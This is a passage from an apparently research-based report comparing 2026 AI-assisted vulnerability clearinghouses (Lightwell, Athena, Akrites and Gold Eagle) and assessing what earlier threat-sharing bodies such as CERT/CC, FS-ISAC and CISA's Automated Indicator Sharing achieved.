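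It is unclear who found the flaws. The October release credits Red Hat and IBM, but in July Duffy said that the companies scanned their own products and that the findings in other libraries came from the design partners. Red Hat may have started scanning outside libraries after July, or the 400 may include flaws that the banks found. This matters for judging the Clearinghouse, because flaws from several banks would be evidence that members share what they find, while flaws from Red Hat's own scanners would not.

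#### Do all the fixes go upstream?

The companies' promise to send fixes upstream has become narrower. In an article published after the May announcement, Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, described an "upstream-always mandate" under which Red Hat submits every fix to the original project. The October release says that "applicable fixes" go upstream.

The change could be harmless, because an upstream project has no use for a backport to a version it has abandoned or a fix to code it has deleted. But IBM has not defined "applicable", so IBM could also leave out fixes that a project would want. Even the stronger promise covered only submitting fixes, and a maintainer with a long queue may take months to accept a patch or never accept it.

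Public notices about the fixes are also hard to find. In late August the *Lightwell Network* page of Red Hat's customer portal showed no current security advisories, although IBM had counted more than 7,500 patches. Red Hat may publish the notices elsewhere. Hicks said that the company releases data in the VEX format, which lets software check whether a known flaw affects a particular product, and that most customers would probably not know how to read it.

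#### What do the package counts measure?

The catalogue's 6,500 packages can't be compared directly with the 400 new flaws, because one flaw can require many repaired packages. If ten versions of a library contain the same flaw and Red Hat fixes all ten, it has closed one flaw and produced ten packages. This is realistic, since Guijarro said some customers have the same library hundreds of times in different versions and variants.

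The catalogue also predates the October announcement by three months. Many of its packages probably contain backported fixes for flaws that were already public. These fixes help a bank that cannot upgrade, but they don't show that Lightwell can handle a secret flaw from report to disclosure. IBM has not said how much of the total covers new flaws, or whether it counts each version separately.

#### Do 20,000 engineers work on Lightwell?

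IBM's product page refers to "more than 20,000 dedicated engineers", and Duffy also called them dedicated to the effort. Neither company has said that the engineers work on Lightwell full time. Badani told CSO Online that they would come from the existing staff of IBM and Red Hat, with additions as needed. The May announcement listed a broad set of tasks for them, including upstream maintenance, which some of Red Hat's engineers were already doing.

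The published results suggest that the number of engineers is more likely the number IBM can call on than the number working full time. The results include 400 new flaws in just over four months, or one for every 50 engineers. That ratio understates their work, because they also produced thousands of backports, built the repositories and wrote the AI tools, but it is still very low for a full-time staff of that size.

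Badani said the $5 billion would pay for AI tools and internal infrastructure. The companies have not said over how many years they will spend it, or how much of it they had already budgeted for other work.

#### Which AI models does it use?

IBM says only that Lightwell combines "frontier and open AI models" with human expertise. Badani mentioned models from the leading laboratories and tools the companies had built themselves. Red Hat says it is joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Lightwell's engineers may therefore use Claude Mythos Preview or one of OpenAI's security models, but IBM has not confirmed either.

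The models' names might reveal less about Lightwell's AI than they seem to. Duffy argued that the software around a model, which gives it tools, context and instructions, sometimes matters more than the model itself. Different models are also good at finding different kinds of flaws, so a system can send each task to the one that suits it. To judge Lightwell's AI, a customer would need to know how often its patches fail in testing, how often human reviewers reject them, and how often they cause new problems after installation. IBM has published none of these rates.

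#### How fast are the fixes?

NAND Research's *IBM & Red Hat*, an analysis of the May announcement, noted that the companies had not specified prices, coverage, delivery deadlines or how they would handle previously unknown flaws. Hicks has since given approximate prices, and the repositories cover Java and Python, but the deadlines are still missing. In mid-October IBM promised signed patches "with SLAs" on its product page but gave no targets. (SLAs, or service-level agreements, normally commit a supplier to measurable targets such as a response time.) IBM has also not reported how long Lightwell has taken, on average, to produce a repaired package after a member reports a flaw.

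The backlog of fixes may soon move from Red Hat, which writes them, to the customers who install them. Hicks described a hypothetical catalogue of 10,000 packages that grows by another 10,000 a week while Red Hat keeps changing existing ones. He expected the volume of fixes to approach the limit of what customers could understand within about three months. IBM sells a separate product, Concert, that can filter the fixes by their relevance to a customer's systems. Red Hat is also considering dividing Lightwell by industry or programming language, and Hicks has been asking customers to give the company until January to work out how.

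## How do Athena, Akrites and the US government's Gold Eagle differ from Lightwell?

Lightwell is a product, and IBM and Red Hat decide who may buy it. Athena is a coalition led by a rival company, Chainguard. Its members report flaws and help to block attacks that exploit them. Akrites is a non-profit project, co-founded by IBM and Red Hat among others, that tries to get fixes into the original open-source code. Gold Eagle is a US government programme that screens reports of flaws and passes them to the people who can fix the software.

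The four overlap. JPMorganChase was an early adopter of Lightwell and is a founding member of both Athena and Akrites, so its engineers could send the same flaw to any of the three.

### Athena

Chainguard sells copies of open-source software that it rebuilds from source and keeps patched. Chainguard (2026) launched the Athena coalition on 15 June 2026, less than three weeks after the Lightwell announcement. The ten other founding members were the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare, the software company Docker, the security firms Corridor and DepthFirst, and the service companies Kyndryl, LTM and PwC. The coalition's page, Chainguard's *Athena*, listed 28 members in November. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, is also a Lightwell partner.

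Some members find flaws using models available to them through programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, then submit those flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Other members, which run networks or sell security tools, build protection that works without a patch. Consultancies help the submitters install the fixes.

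#### One flaw through Athena

Suppose the bank from the Lightwell example belonged to Athena and had found the same flaw in version 5.3.17 of its Java library. The bank submits the finding through an encrypted portal, anonymously if it wishes. Chainguard checks whether another member has already reported the flaw, traces when the library's programmers introduced it, and looks for the same pattern elsewhere. It also checks whether the newest release, 7.0, still contains the flaw, because the answer later determines who discloses it.

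Chainguard then builds a repaired library under embargo. Members can install it from Chainguard Libraries, the company's package repository, for 30 days before disclosure.

Meanwhile, security partners get the details they need to block the attack. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, a progress report from July, explains how the company decides which partners to tell about each flaw. Each partner writes a "capability manifest" listing the software it cares about, the kinds of flaw it can block and how much notice it needs. A firewall maker might write that it can inspect uploaded documents and needs five days' notice. Chainguard's staff review every manifest by hand, and a filter then matches each new flaw against all of them. Partners accept or decline each flaw they receive, and Chainguard uses their answers to adjust the filter.

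IBM has published no such rules for Lightwell's partners. However, Chainguard was still collecting manifests and building the filter when it described the rules, and it has not published results from the scheme.

If version 7.0 also contains the flaw, Akrites takes the fix to the library's maintainer. If only older versions contain it, the maintainer has nothing left to fix, so Chainguard handles the disclosure itself and publishes the patch files on disclosure day. Athena therefore offers more to non-paying companies than Lightwell does. A company that runs version 5.3.17 can use Chainguard's backport without paying anyone, although it gets the patch later than members do and has to build the library itself.

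Chainguard reports that a large share of Athena's flaws are of this kind, already fixed in the newest release and unlikely ever to get a CVE number. Most scanners rely on the CVE list or the NVD, so they miss these flaws in the old version. Chainguard publishes records of them in OSV, a machine-readable format for vulnerability data, and partners can use the records to warn their customers.

#### What does "processed" mean?

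Athena's figures of 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches date from its launch. By 8 July it had processed more than 40,000 findings. Chainguard counts a finding as "processed" once a member has sent it in. Its essay *Summer of Clearinghouses* describes the same 20,000 findings as "taken in", and its July release treats the rise to 40,000 as a doubling of intake.

The Athena page now gives a different figure, 21,175 "validated zero days". A zero-day is a flaw that defenders have had no time to prepare for, usually because its finder has not disclosed it. The 21,175 are about 53% of the findings received by July, but probably a smaller share of all findings, because members will have sent more since then. Some of the remaining findings may be duplicates or false reports, and others may still be waiting for someone to check them. Chainguard has not published a breakdown, and the page has no newer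 count of patches.

In its July figures, Chainguard classed 42% of the flaws members submitted as high or critical in severity, and 86% as flaws that an attacker can reach over a network. The 42% is closer to the maintainers' ratings in Garrity's comparison than to Claude's, so Athena's members or staff may be correcting the models' ratings, though they may also be looking at different software. The same post gives inconsistent figures, 7% and 11%, for the share of flaws in packages more than five years old.

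### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Citi, Vodafone and the operators of both commercial clearinghouses. Akrites concentrates on getting fixes accepted by the projects that own the code, which is the hardest step for Lightwell and Athena to complete alone.

Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, provides the initial funding. Members contribute additional money, engineers or both. The Linux Foundation has not published a budget or the number of engineers.

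Akrites' shared response team is meant to follow a single disclosure process. According to a passage from the Akrites website that circulated on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026), five people can now report the same flaw in a popular library in one week, each describing it differently. The response team would merge those reports, help prepare a fix and agree on a disclosure date. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, said maintainers should get confirmed flaws and well-tested fixes instead of duplicate and conflicting reports.

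#### The maintainer of last resort

If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort". Chainguard says this means looking after the package, releasing a fix for the current version and handling disclosures until a permanent maintainer returns. Lightwell also repairs abandoned packages, but only its customers receive the repaired copies. Akrites intends its fixes for everyone, but promises them only for the latest version.

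Some developers dislike the idea. On the Openwall list in August, one predicted that the Linux Foundation would fork projects whose maintainers were too slow, meaning it would copy their code and develop the copy separately. The developer had also heard that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits, and complained that maintainers had gone without financial support for 20 years.

David A. Wheeler, a software security specialist, answered that the last-resort role applies only where nobody is maintaining the package. The announcement supports him, but it does not define "active", so a volunteer who answers email once a month might or might not count. Chainguard estimates that coordinated disclosure, done well, might reach half of the projects at best, and that the rest need a backstop. If so, Akrites will often have to decide whether a package still has an active maintainer.

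Rebecca Rumbul of the Rust Foundation, a founding member, welcomed a promise of "financial, and full-time support", but the Linux Foundation has not said whether individual maintainers will receive any money, or how much.

Another participant on the list worried that Akrites would duplicate the "distros" list, a private mailing list where the makers of Linux systems share flaws before disclosing them publicly. Someone replying on the Openwall list argued that the two work at different stages, since Akrites starts with the intake of new reports. The journalist and Linux developer Jonathan Corbet had a more basic doubt about whether embargoes still make sense when other people's AI models can find the same flaws.

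#### Has Akrites started work?

Chainguard expected to send the first wave of Athena's fixes through Akrites in July, but Athena's disclosures began on 28 September. In November Chainguard's page still described Akrites as "spinning up" its response team, which suggests the team was incomplete five months after the launch, unless Chainguard had not updated the text.

Akrites has not published totals for reports received, fixes accepted or packages it has taken over. One of its founders, Varun Badhwar of the security company Endor Labs, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in the preceding months had a patch.

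### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

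Under the order, the clearinghouse should "deconflict" scanning, so that two organisations do not search the same code for the same flaws. It should also discover and validate flaws, coordinate and prioritise fixes, and distribute patches.

The deadline was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws.

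#### Who runs it?

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's report from the launch, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) instead describes the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) as joint managers. CISA has published the instructions for reporting flaws. The Department of War's role is the least clear. The order involves it through the NSA, and at the launch Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a "wartime footing" but described no specific task.

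At the launch, a senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would rank and fix flaws together. They would also use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws. A month earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline because of security concerns, and relaxed the order only after some weeks. The official also acknowledged that the administrators were still building a system to send flaws to the organisations that need them without leaking the details.

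In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), K&L Gates expects Gold Eagle to focus on financial institutions early on, based on the Treasury's statements. That would resemble Lightwell, whose early adopters were all financial companies.

#### How reports enter through VINCE

Gold Eagle relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website for handling vulnerability reports. CISA sponsors VINCE, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts it. VINCE is older than Gold Eagle, although CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* called it a new platform named "VINTS", probably because reporters misheard the name on the press call.

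To use VINCE, a finder opens an account and files a report. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* notes that finders can stay anonymous by using an email address and username that don't identify them, though this limits their part in later discussions. The CERT Coordination Center, a team at the institute, then decides whether to step in. Its listed reasons for doing so include a vendor that has not answered for about two weeks, a flaw that affects several vendors, and a flaw that could cause damage across a whole country. If the team accepts the report, it opens a case in which the finder, the vendors and the coordinators can discuss the flaw.

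VINCE was therefore meant for cases that a finder and a vendor cannot easily settle themselves. But if a company's AI model produces 2,000 findings in a week, somebody has to sort them before the coordinators can open any cases.

In its fact sheet of 14 August, CISA assigns that sorting to Gold Eagle, which it calls "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports of flaws found with AI. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that reports meeting CISA's requirements then open cases in VINCE. People who find flaws in traditional ways should keep using VINCE directly. CISA stressed that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them.

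This is a smaller job than the executive order describes. A sorting program can show CISA that five companies have reported the same flaw, but it doesn't write a patch or stop those companies from scanning the same code again. CISA may have described only its own part of the programme. Until the Treasury publicly describes the rest, outsiders can be reasonably confident only about the intake.

The intake has changed since then. CERT/CC announced that CISA would launch VINCE-NT, a successor to VINCE, on 17 September, and that after 17 November anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to file it there. The institute keeps the old VINCE for its own cases. Gold Eagle's reports presumably now become cases in VINCE-NT, so CISA's staff would manage them instead of the institute's.

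#### What has happened since September?

The government has published no results for Gold Eagle, including the number of reports, fixes or participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* reported in July that the White House had not named the open-source organisations involved.

On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. CISA has no visible role in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force will deal with the same AI companies and infrastructure operators as Gold Eagle, but it is unclear whether it will direct Gold Eagle, advise it or do neither. If it directs Gold Eagle,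 CISA could have little say in the policy behind the reports it handles.

### The dispute over Gold Eagle

The government argues that organisations waste money by unknowingly scanning the same software, and that Gold Eagle can prevent this duplication and give defenders a ranked list of what to fix. The White House says Gold Eagle needed no new powers or resources. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, who thinks the smallest infrastructure operators and local governments could gain most because they cannot find flaws themselves. These organisations are unlikely to pay nearly $1 million for Lightwell Network.

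Unlike a software company, a government also has intelligence agencies that watch which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into. This information could help maintainers and operators decide what to fix first. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed several specialists a month after the launch and found the most support for Gold Eagle's potential role in publicising patches and the least for its plans to coordinate scanning.

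Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, sees value in a body that validates findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she doubts that Gold Eagle can coordinate scanning, because researchers in other countries will keep scanning whatever they like. She would settle for government agencies coordinating their own scans. Her main worry is staffing. In a post for Luta Security, she compared a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to handle reports to "an organism without a digestive system". She said the CERT Coordination Center lacks the money for enough analysts, and reports might wait for weeks or months.

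Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before analysts saw them. That would shorten the queue, but a person still has to persuade vendors to answer, agree on dates and settle disagreements. CISA now manages its own cases in VINCE-NT, so much of this work probably falls to an agency that has itself lost staff.

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, sees "no need for the government to step in here". He thinks the private sector is doing well. He says Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, but the Trump administration then cut much of its staff and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He would rehire the staff and rebuild the partnerships. Noah Ringler, who used to work on AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also asked why the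 government had not put more resources into the existing bodies.

Stamos's praise for the private sector deserves some skepticism because his company, Corridor, is a founding member of Athena. The praise is also hard to reconcile with the number of reported flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that remain open. His case for CISA is stronger, but it concerns which agency should do the work, and a restored CISA could run Gold Eagle.

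Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, wants the government to tell people about vulnerabilities and what they can do about them. He does not expect finders to report to Gold Eagle first, but thinks it could be useful when a flaw needs national coordination. He called the concern about validation "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from invented ones.

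Lorenc and Moussouris disagree less about validation than they seem to. The high confirmation rate for Anthropic's findings supports Lorenc. But some real bugs are not security flaws, as the curl reports showed, and a clearinghouse that caught reports of these bugs would save maintainers the time Moussouris refers to. Gold Eagle would need people who know the software to do this, and neither the Treasury nor CISA has said how many it has.

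Fewer people defend the choice of the Treasury. It has some reason to be involved, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris objected that it has no experience of coordinating disclosures and no relationships with researchers, while the CERT Coordination Center has built trust over decades. Gold Eagle's reporters must also trust the Treasury with secrets. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that an intruder gained access to some systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November.

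The critics' arguments support a narrower Gold Eagle that ranks flaws and warns users of the affected software. CISA already does something similar with its list of exploited flaws, so it is the natural agency to lead. Companies will also want to know what legal protection they have when they report a flaw that has no fix. At the launch, the senior official said the effort depended on the 2015 Act, the US law that shields companies that share threat information.

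### The four compared

| | Lightwell | Athena | Akrites | Gold Eagle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard | Linux Foundation | US Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War |
| Funding | Customers' fees; $5 billion commitment from IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard; amount not public | Alpha-Omega, plus members' money and engineers | Existing federal resources; amount not public |
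| Who may submit | Clearinghouse members | Coalition members, anonymously if they wish | Participating organisations, including Athena | AI companies, infrastructure operators and other finders, voluntarily |
| Who gets fixes early | Clearinghouse members, possibly Network customers | Members, for 30 days; security partners get details for blocking attacks | Critical infrastructure operators, on terms not yet public | Not public |
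| Upstream policy | Submits "applicable" fixes | Uses Akrites for flaws in the latest version; publishes patches for older ones | Returns fixes to the original project on the maintainer's terms | Coordinates with vendors and maintainers through CISA |
| Published results | About 400 new flaws fixed in Java libraries; more than 7,500 patches in all | 21,175 validated flaws; more than 2,000 patches by June | No totals | No totals |

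The results in the last row are not comparable because IBM counts new flaws it has fixed, while Chainguard's larger number covers flaws it has confirmed, whether or not anyone has fixed them.

In *Summer of Clearinghouses*, Lorenc argued that the number of findings is the wrong thing to boast about, since a finding in a database protects nobody. Lorenc proposed two better measures: the median time from a finding to a rebuilt, tested and signed fix, and the share of shipped fixes that the upstream projects have accepted. Lorenc promised that Chainguard would publish both for Athena, but Chainguard's Athena page had neither in November.

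#### Time from finding to fix

None of the four operators has published a median fix time for secret flaws. Chainguard says it fixes most CVEs in about two days, but those flaws are public, and its system usually starts when an advisory appears. Chainguard often has to write the fix itself for Athena's flaws, so the two-day figure is a poor guide to how long those fixes take.

The dates of Athena's launch and first disclosures give a rough idea of how long the public waits for fixes. Chainguard had generated more than 2,000 patches by 15 June, and its disclosures began 105 days later, on 28 September. Unless it quietly published some of those fixes in the meantime, everyone outside the coalition waited at least that long. This is longer than the 90 days finders conventionally allow, and much longer than the 30 days of early access Chainguard describes. Lorenc had warned that the process of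 getting fixes upstream at this scale was only weeks old, so the first wave may have been unusually slow.

Lorenc's measure would not include this delay, because it stops when the operator ships the fix to its members. An operator could fix every flaw in two days, keep the fixes private for a year and still score well. It would be better to also publish the median time to public disclosure.

The median time to fix also depends on whether unfixed flaws are counted. Suppose a clearinghouse receives ten flaws and fixes three of them, after one, two and three days. If it counts only the fixed flaws, the median is two days. If it counts all ten, there is no median yet, because more than half are still open. An operator that fixed the easy flaws first and counted only those would report a short median even as its backlog grew.

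Gold Eagle does not appear to ship its own packages, so the equivalent measure would be the time from a report to the vendor's patch. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start so that people could later judge whether the programme had helped. The government has not published a baseline, if it recorded one.

#### Share of fixes accepted upstream

Lightwell has no published figure for the share of its fixes accepted upstream. The closest published figure is from Chainguard, which wrote in July that only about 6% of the findings from one major programme, which it did not name, got upstream. The share of fixes accepted would be higher, because some findings had no fix to submit. This share is a better measure for Akrites than for the other operators, because Akrites's main purpose is to get fixes accepted.

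A fair comparison of the share of each operator's fixes accepted upstream would leave out fixes that upstream projects have no use for. Suppose a clearinghouse ships 100 fixes. If 60 are backports for flaws that the newest release no longer contains, and maintainers accept 20 of the other 40, the share accepted is 20% of all fixes but 50% of those that could have gone upstream. Lightwell and Athena both produce many backports, so counting them could change the result a great deal.

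Lorenc has a stake in these measures, since Chainguard's main strength is an automated system for rebuilding packages, and a test of speed favours it. Chainguard looks worse on the upstream measure, and admits that its early numbers "won't be pretty". Neither measure covers what happens after a fix ships. Opet wants Akrites to judge itself by the patches that operators install rather than the patches it publishes. Installed patches are harder to count, because only the banks, hospitals and power companies know which version they are running.

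## What have earlier cybersecurity sharing bodies achieved?

None of the 2026 clearinghouses has operated long enough to show whether it prevents attacks. Older sharing bodies have run for between ten and nearly forty years, and government auditors have reviewed one of them every two years. But the available figures are mostly counts of members and messages, and almost none measure attacks prevented.

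The CERT Coordination Center handles unfixed flaws, as clearinghouses do, but the other older bodies mainly share indicators. These are signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that criminals use or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Companies use them to recognise or block attacks. A flaw report is more dangerous to share, because an attacker who obtains it learns how to break in.

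### The CERT Coordination Center

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a Cornell graduate student, began copying itself across the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, the worm slowed the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm, and each group understood parts of it. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA, helped them check and distribute their fixes. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) credits an informal network of internet users and administrators with ending the outbreak.

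Scherlis and Squires recommended a permanent team, and the Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, twelve days after the worm appeared. Scherlis says the founders wanted "a safe focal point for collaboration", where institutions could share information they would not want to make public. The team, now the CERT Coordination Center, became a neutral broker between the people who find flaws and the vendors who have to fix them. The centre doesn't sell the software, so a finder and a vendor who distrust each other can both deal with it. If a vendor ignores a finder, the centre's staff can try their own contacts at the company.

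These contacts are the centre's most concrete achievement. By the mid-2010s it had secure channels to about 800 software developers. The division that housed it had 250 people and a $70 million budget, mostly from the government, although much of its work had shifted from emergencies to research and training. The founders never expected one team to serve everyone because, Scherlis said, "nobody would trust that team sufficiently." In 1990 they set up the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which had 313 member teams in 68 countries when Communications of the ACM published its history.

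All these figures measure capacity. Measuring the centre's effect would require knowing how quickly vendors would have fixed the same flaws without it. Even with better staffing, the centre could not bind attackers to the release dates it brokers between vendors and finders. CERT/CC warns in its guide to disclosure that vendors and finders often forget about attackers when they agree on a date.

CISA has moved its own cases to VINCE-NT, so people who trusted a university with details of unfixed vulnerabilities now have to decide whether they trust a government agency as much.

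### FS-ISAC and the Traffic Light Protocol

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to set up a centre for collecting, analysing and sharing information about threats. Each sector instead built its own information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Financial companies founded theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and it now has thousands of members.

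Suppose criminals email a malicious attachment to staff at a bank that belongs to FS-ISAC. The bank sends the centre the sender's address and the file's fingerprint, and can ask it to leave out the bank's name when it passes these details to other members. They can then search their own email for the same file.

The bank also has to say how far the message may travel. For this it uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains:

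| Label | Who may see the message |
| --- | --- |
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

If the bank labels its message AMBER, another member may share the details with its own security team and any clients who need them to protect themselves, but may not post the details online. The label doesn't encrypt the message, so a careless or dishonest recipient can ignore it. It works if recipients want to keep receiving messages and expect the sender to find out about a leak.

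The same secrecy makes FS-ISAC hard to evaluate, because outside researchers cannot see most of what its members exchange. ISACs generally rely on dues, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*, and FS-ISAC members' willingness to pay is some evidence that they value the exchange. But Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that insurers take ISAC membership into account when they cover local governments, so a member could have a good reason to renew even if it didn't use the information it received.

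Membership is also a poor measure of contribution. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) examined the full history of a sharing platform run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Of its nearly 1,900 member organisations, 1,423 (about 75%) had shared nothing with the wider community. Some may have shared privately with a smaller group, and organisations that only receive indicators can still use them to block attacks.

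### Automated Indicator Sharing

A person often has to read an ISAC alert and decide what to do. In 2016 CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that sends indicators directly from one computer to another. It was the main sharing system that resulted from the 2015 Act.

AIS uses two standards. STIX is a format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions over an encrypted web connection. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim et al., 2024) reproduces a STIX record that contains the address of a server controlling some malware, the malware's name and a rule for detecting its traffic. An analyst writes such a record and uploads it to a TAXII server. A subscriber's computer then collects the record, extracts the address and adds it to the firewall's block list, without anyone at the subscriber having to read it. AIS also automatically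 flags personal information so that CISA's analysts can remove any that is irrelevant to the threat.

#### How much did participants share?

The 2015 Act required regular audits by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives annual totals, which include a smaller category called defensive measures:

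| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The collapse in 2022 was mostly due to one federal agency that stopped sharing after supplying about 9 million indicators. The auditors said it stopped because of "unspecified security concerns", according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The auditors also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

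The recovery in 2024 was just as narrow, because it depended on a single company. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal feed, more than 4 million in each. If the annual total adds the feeds together, it counts many of the platform's indicators twice, and all the other participants combined shared fewer than 2.3 million. AIS had about a third as many participants as in 2020, even though the total for 2024 looks like a return to the peak.

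#### Were the indicators any use?

The quality of shared information was already a problem while the volume was rising. DHS OIG (2020) found limited progress on quality in 2017 and 2018. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found the same for 2019 and 2020, when sharing peaked. Participants told the auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on.

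A company that receives an internet address without context can't tell what the server did, when it did it, or whether ordinary customers use it too. Blocking the address may cut off legitimate traffic, but investigating each address first loses the speed that automation was meant to provide. Some participants also received false alarms about addresses or files that were known to be harmless, and CISA responded by improving a list of items to keep out of the feed.

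The auditors traced these problems partly to the software, which left some useful fields optional or restricted, and partly to staffing. The department had too few people on AIS and lost two contractor positions in August 2021. Smaller agencies and companies lacked the staff to convert their reports into STIX, so they could only send them by email. An upgrade in March 2022 added fields for context and a confidence score, but participation fell again the next year.

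CISA could not confirm how many indicators it had shared. It had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 because it lacked staff, and employees had to ask a contractor to query the databases. When the auditors tried to trace the totals for 2019 and 2020, they received contradictory and incomplete documents. The early rows in the table are therefore less certain than the exact figures in the original make them look.

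The evidence on AIS's usefulness comes from few people. For the 2022 audit, the inspector general's staff interviewed eight organisations and received four survey responses. For the 2025 audit, they asked 135 participants for their views and ten replied, all from the private sector. Those interviewed in 2025 said AIS was useful and effective, but satisfied users may be more likely to answer, so this praise is no more reliable than the earlier complaints.

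Even so, auditors concluded every time that CISA had met the Act's basic requirements. Inspectors general across the government also judged sharing under the Act adequate in a joint report, though they found barriers, according to Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*. These findings are compatible with the complaints because the Act mainly requires agencies to have procedures, classify information properly and keep track of security clearances, all of which an agency can do even if its subscribers ignore the feed.

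The auditors did not count attacks that AIS had prevented. Their closest example was the 2021 response to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers had tampered with widely used network software. Shared malware samples helped CISA and a military cyber unit trace the malware's origins. Running AIS costs an average of $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. The cost per user is lower because ISACs and commercial products pass the indicators on to others.

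### What researchers found in the shared data

Academic studies suggest that the weaknesses of AIS are common among sharing systems. Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX records from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. The sources produced an average of 2,063 unique records a day, while one testing institute registered over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. One record can help protect against many related programs, so the gap in protection is smaller than the difference between these figures, but most new malware evidently never appeared in the public feeds.

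More than 90% of the data consisted of malware fingerprints and web addresses, which attackers can easily change. Web addresses were shared promptly, with about 72% appearing in the feeds no later than on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many security products. Malware fingerprints arrived much later, often too late to help. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only a day. Only 0.09% of indicators included a rule that a security system could use to detect the attack automatically. The study covers only public sources, so private exchanges such as FS-ISAC may do better.

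A larger membership does not necessarily make a sharing body more effective. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) examines the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people who collected web domains that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. The coalition gathered domains mostly from existing industry sources. Members also submitted new ones, but the coalition added a domain to its block list only if enough products on VirusTotal had already flagged it. This rule kept false alarms low but excluded many of the members' own discoveries. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19.

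The volunteers did find new domains in their specialty, COVID-19. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the whole list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The COVID-19 domains were therefore the most useful part of the list, but they were a small part, and the coalition's quality control tended to exclude them. Bouwman and colleagues measured whether the domains were new, which is a better indicator of benefit than the number of messages, but doesn't show how many attacks were prevented.

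### The MS-ISAC loses its federal money

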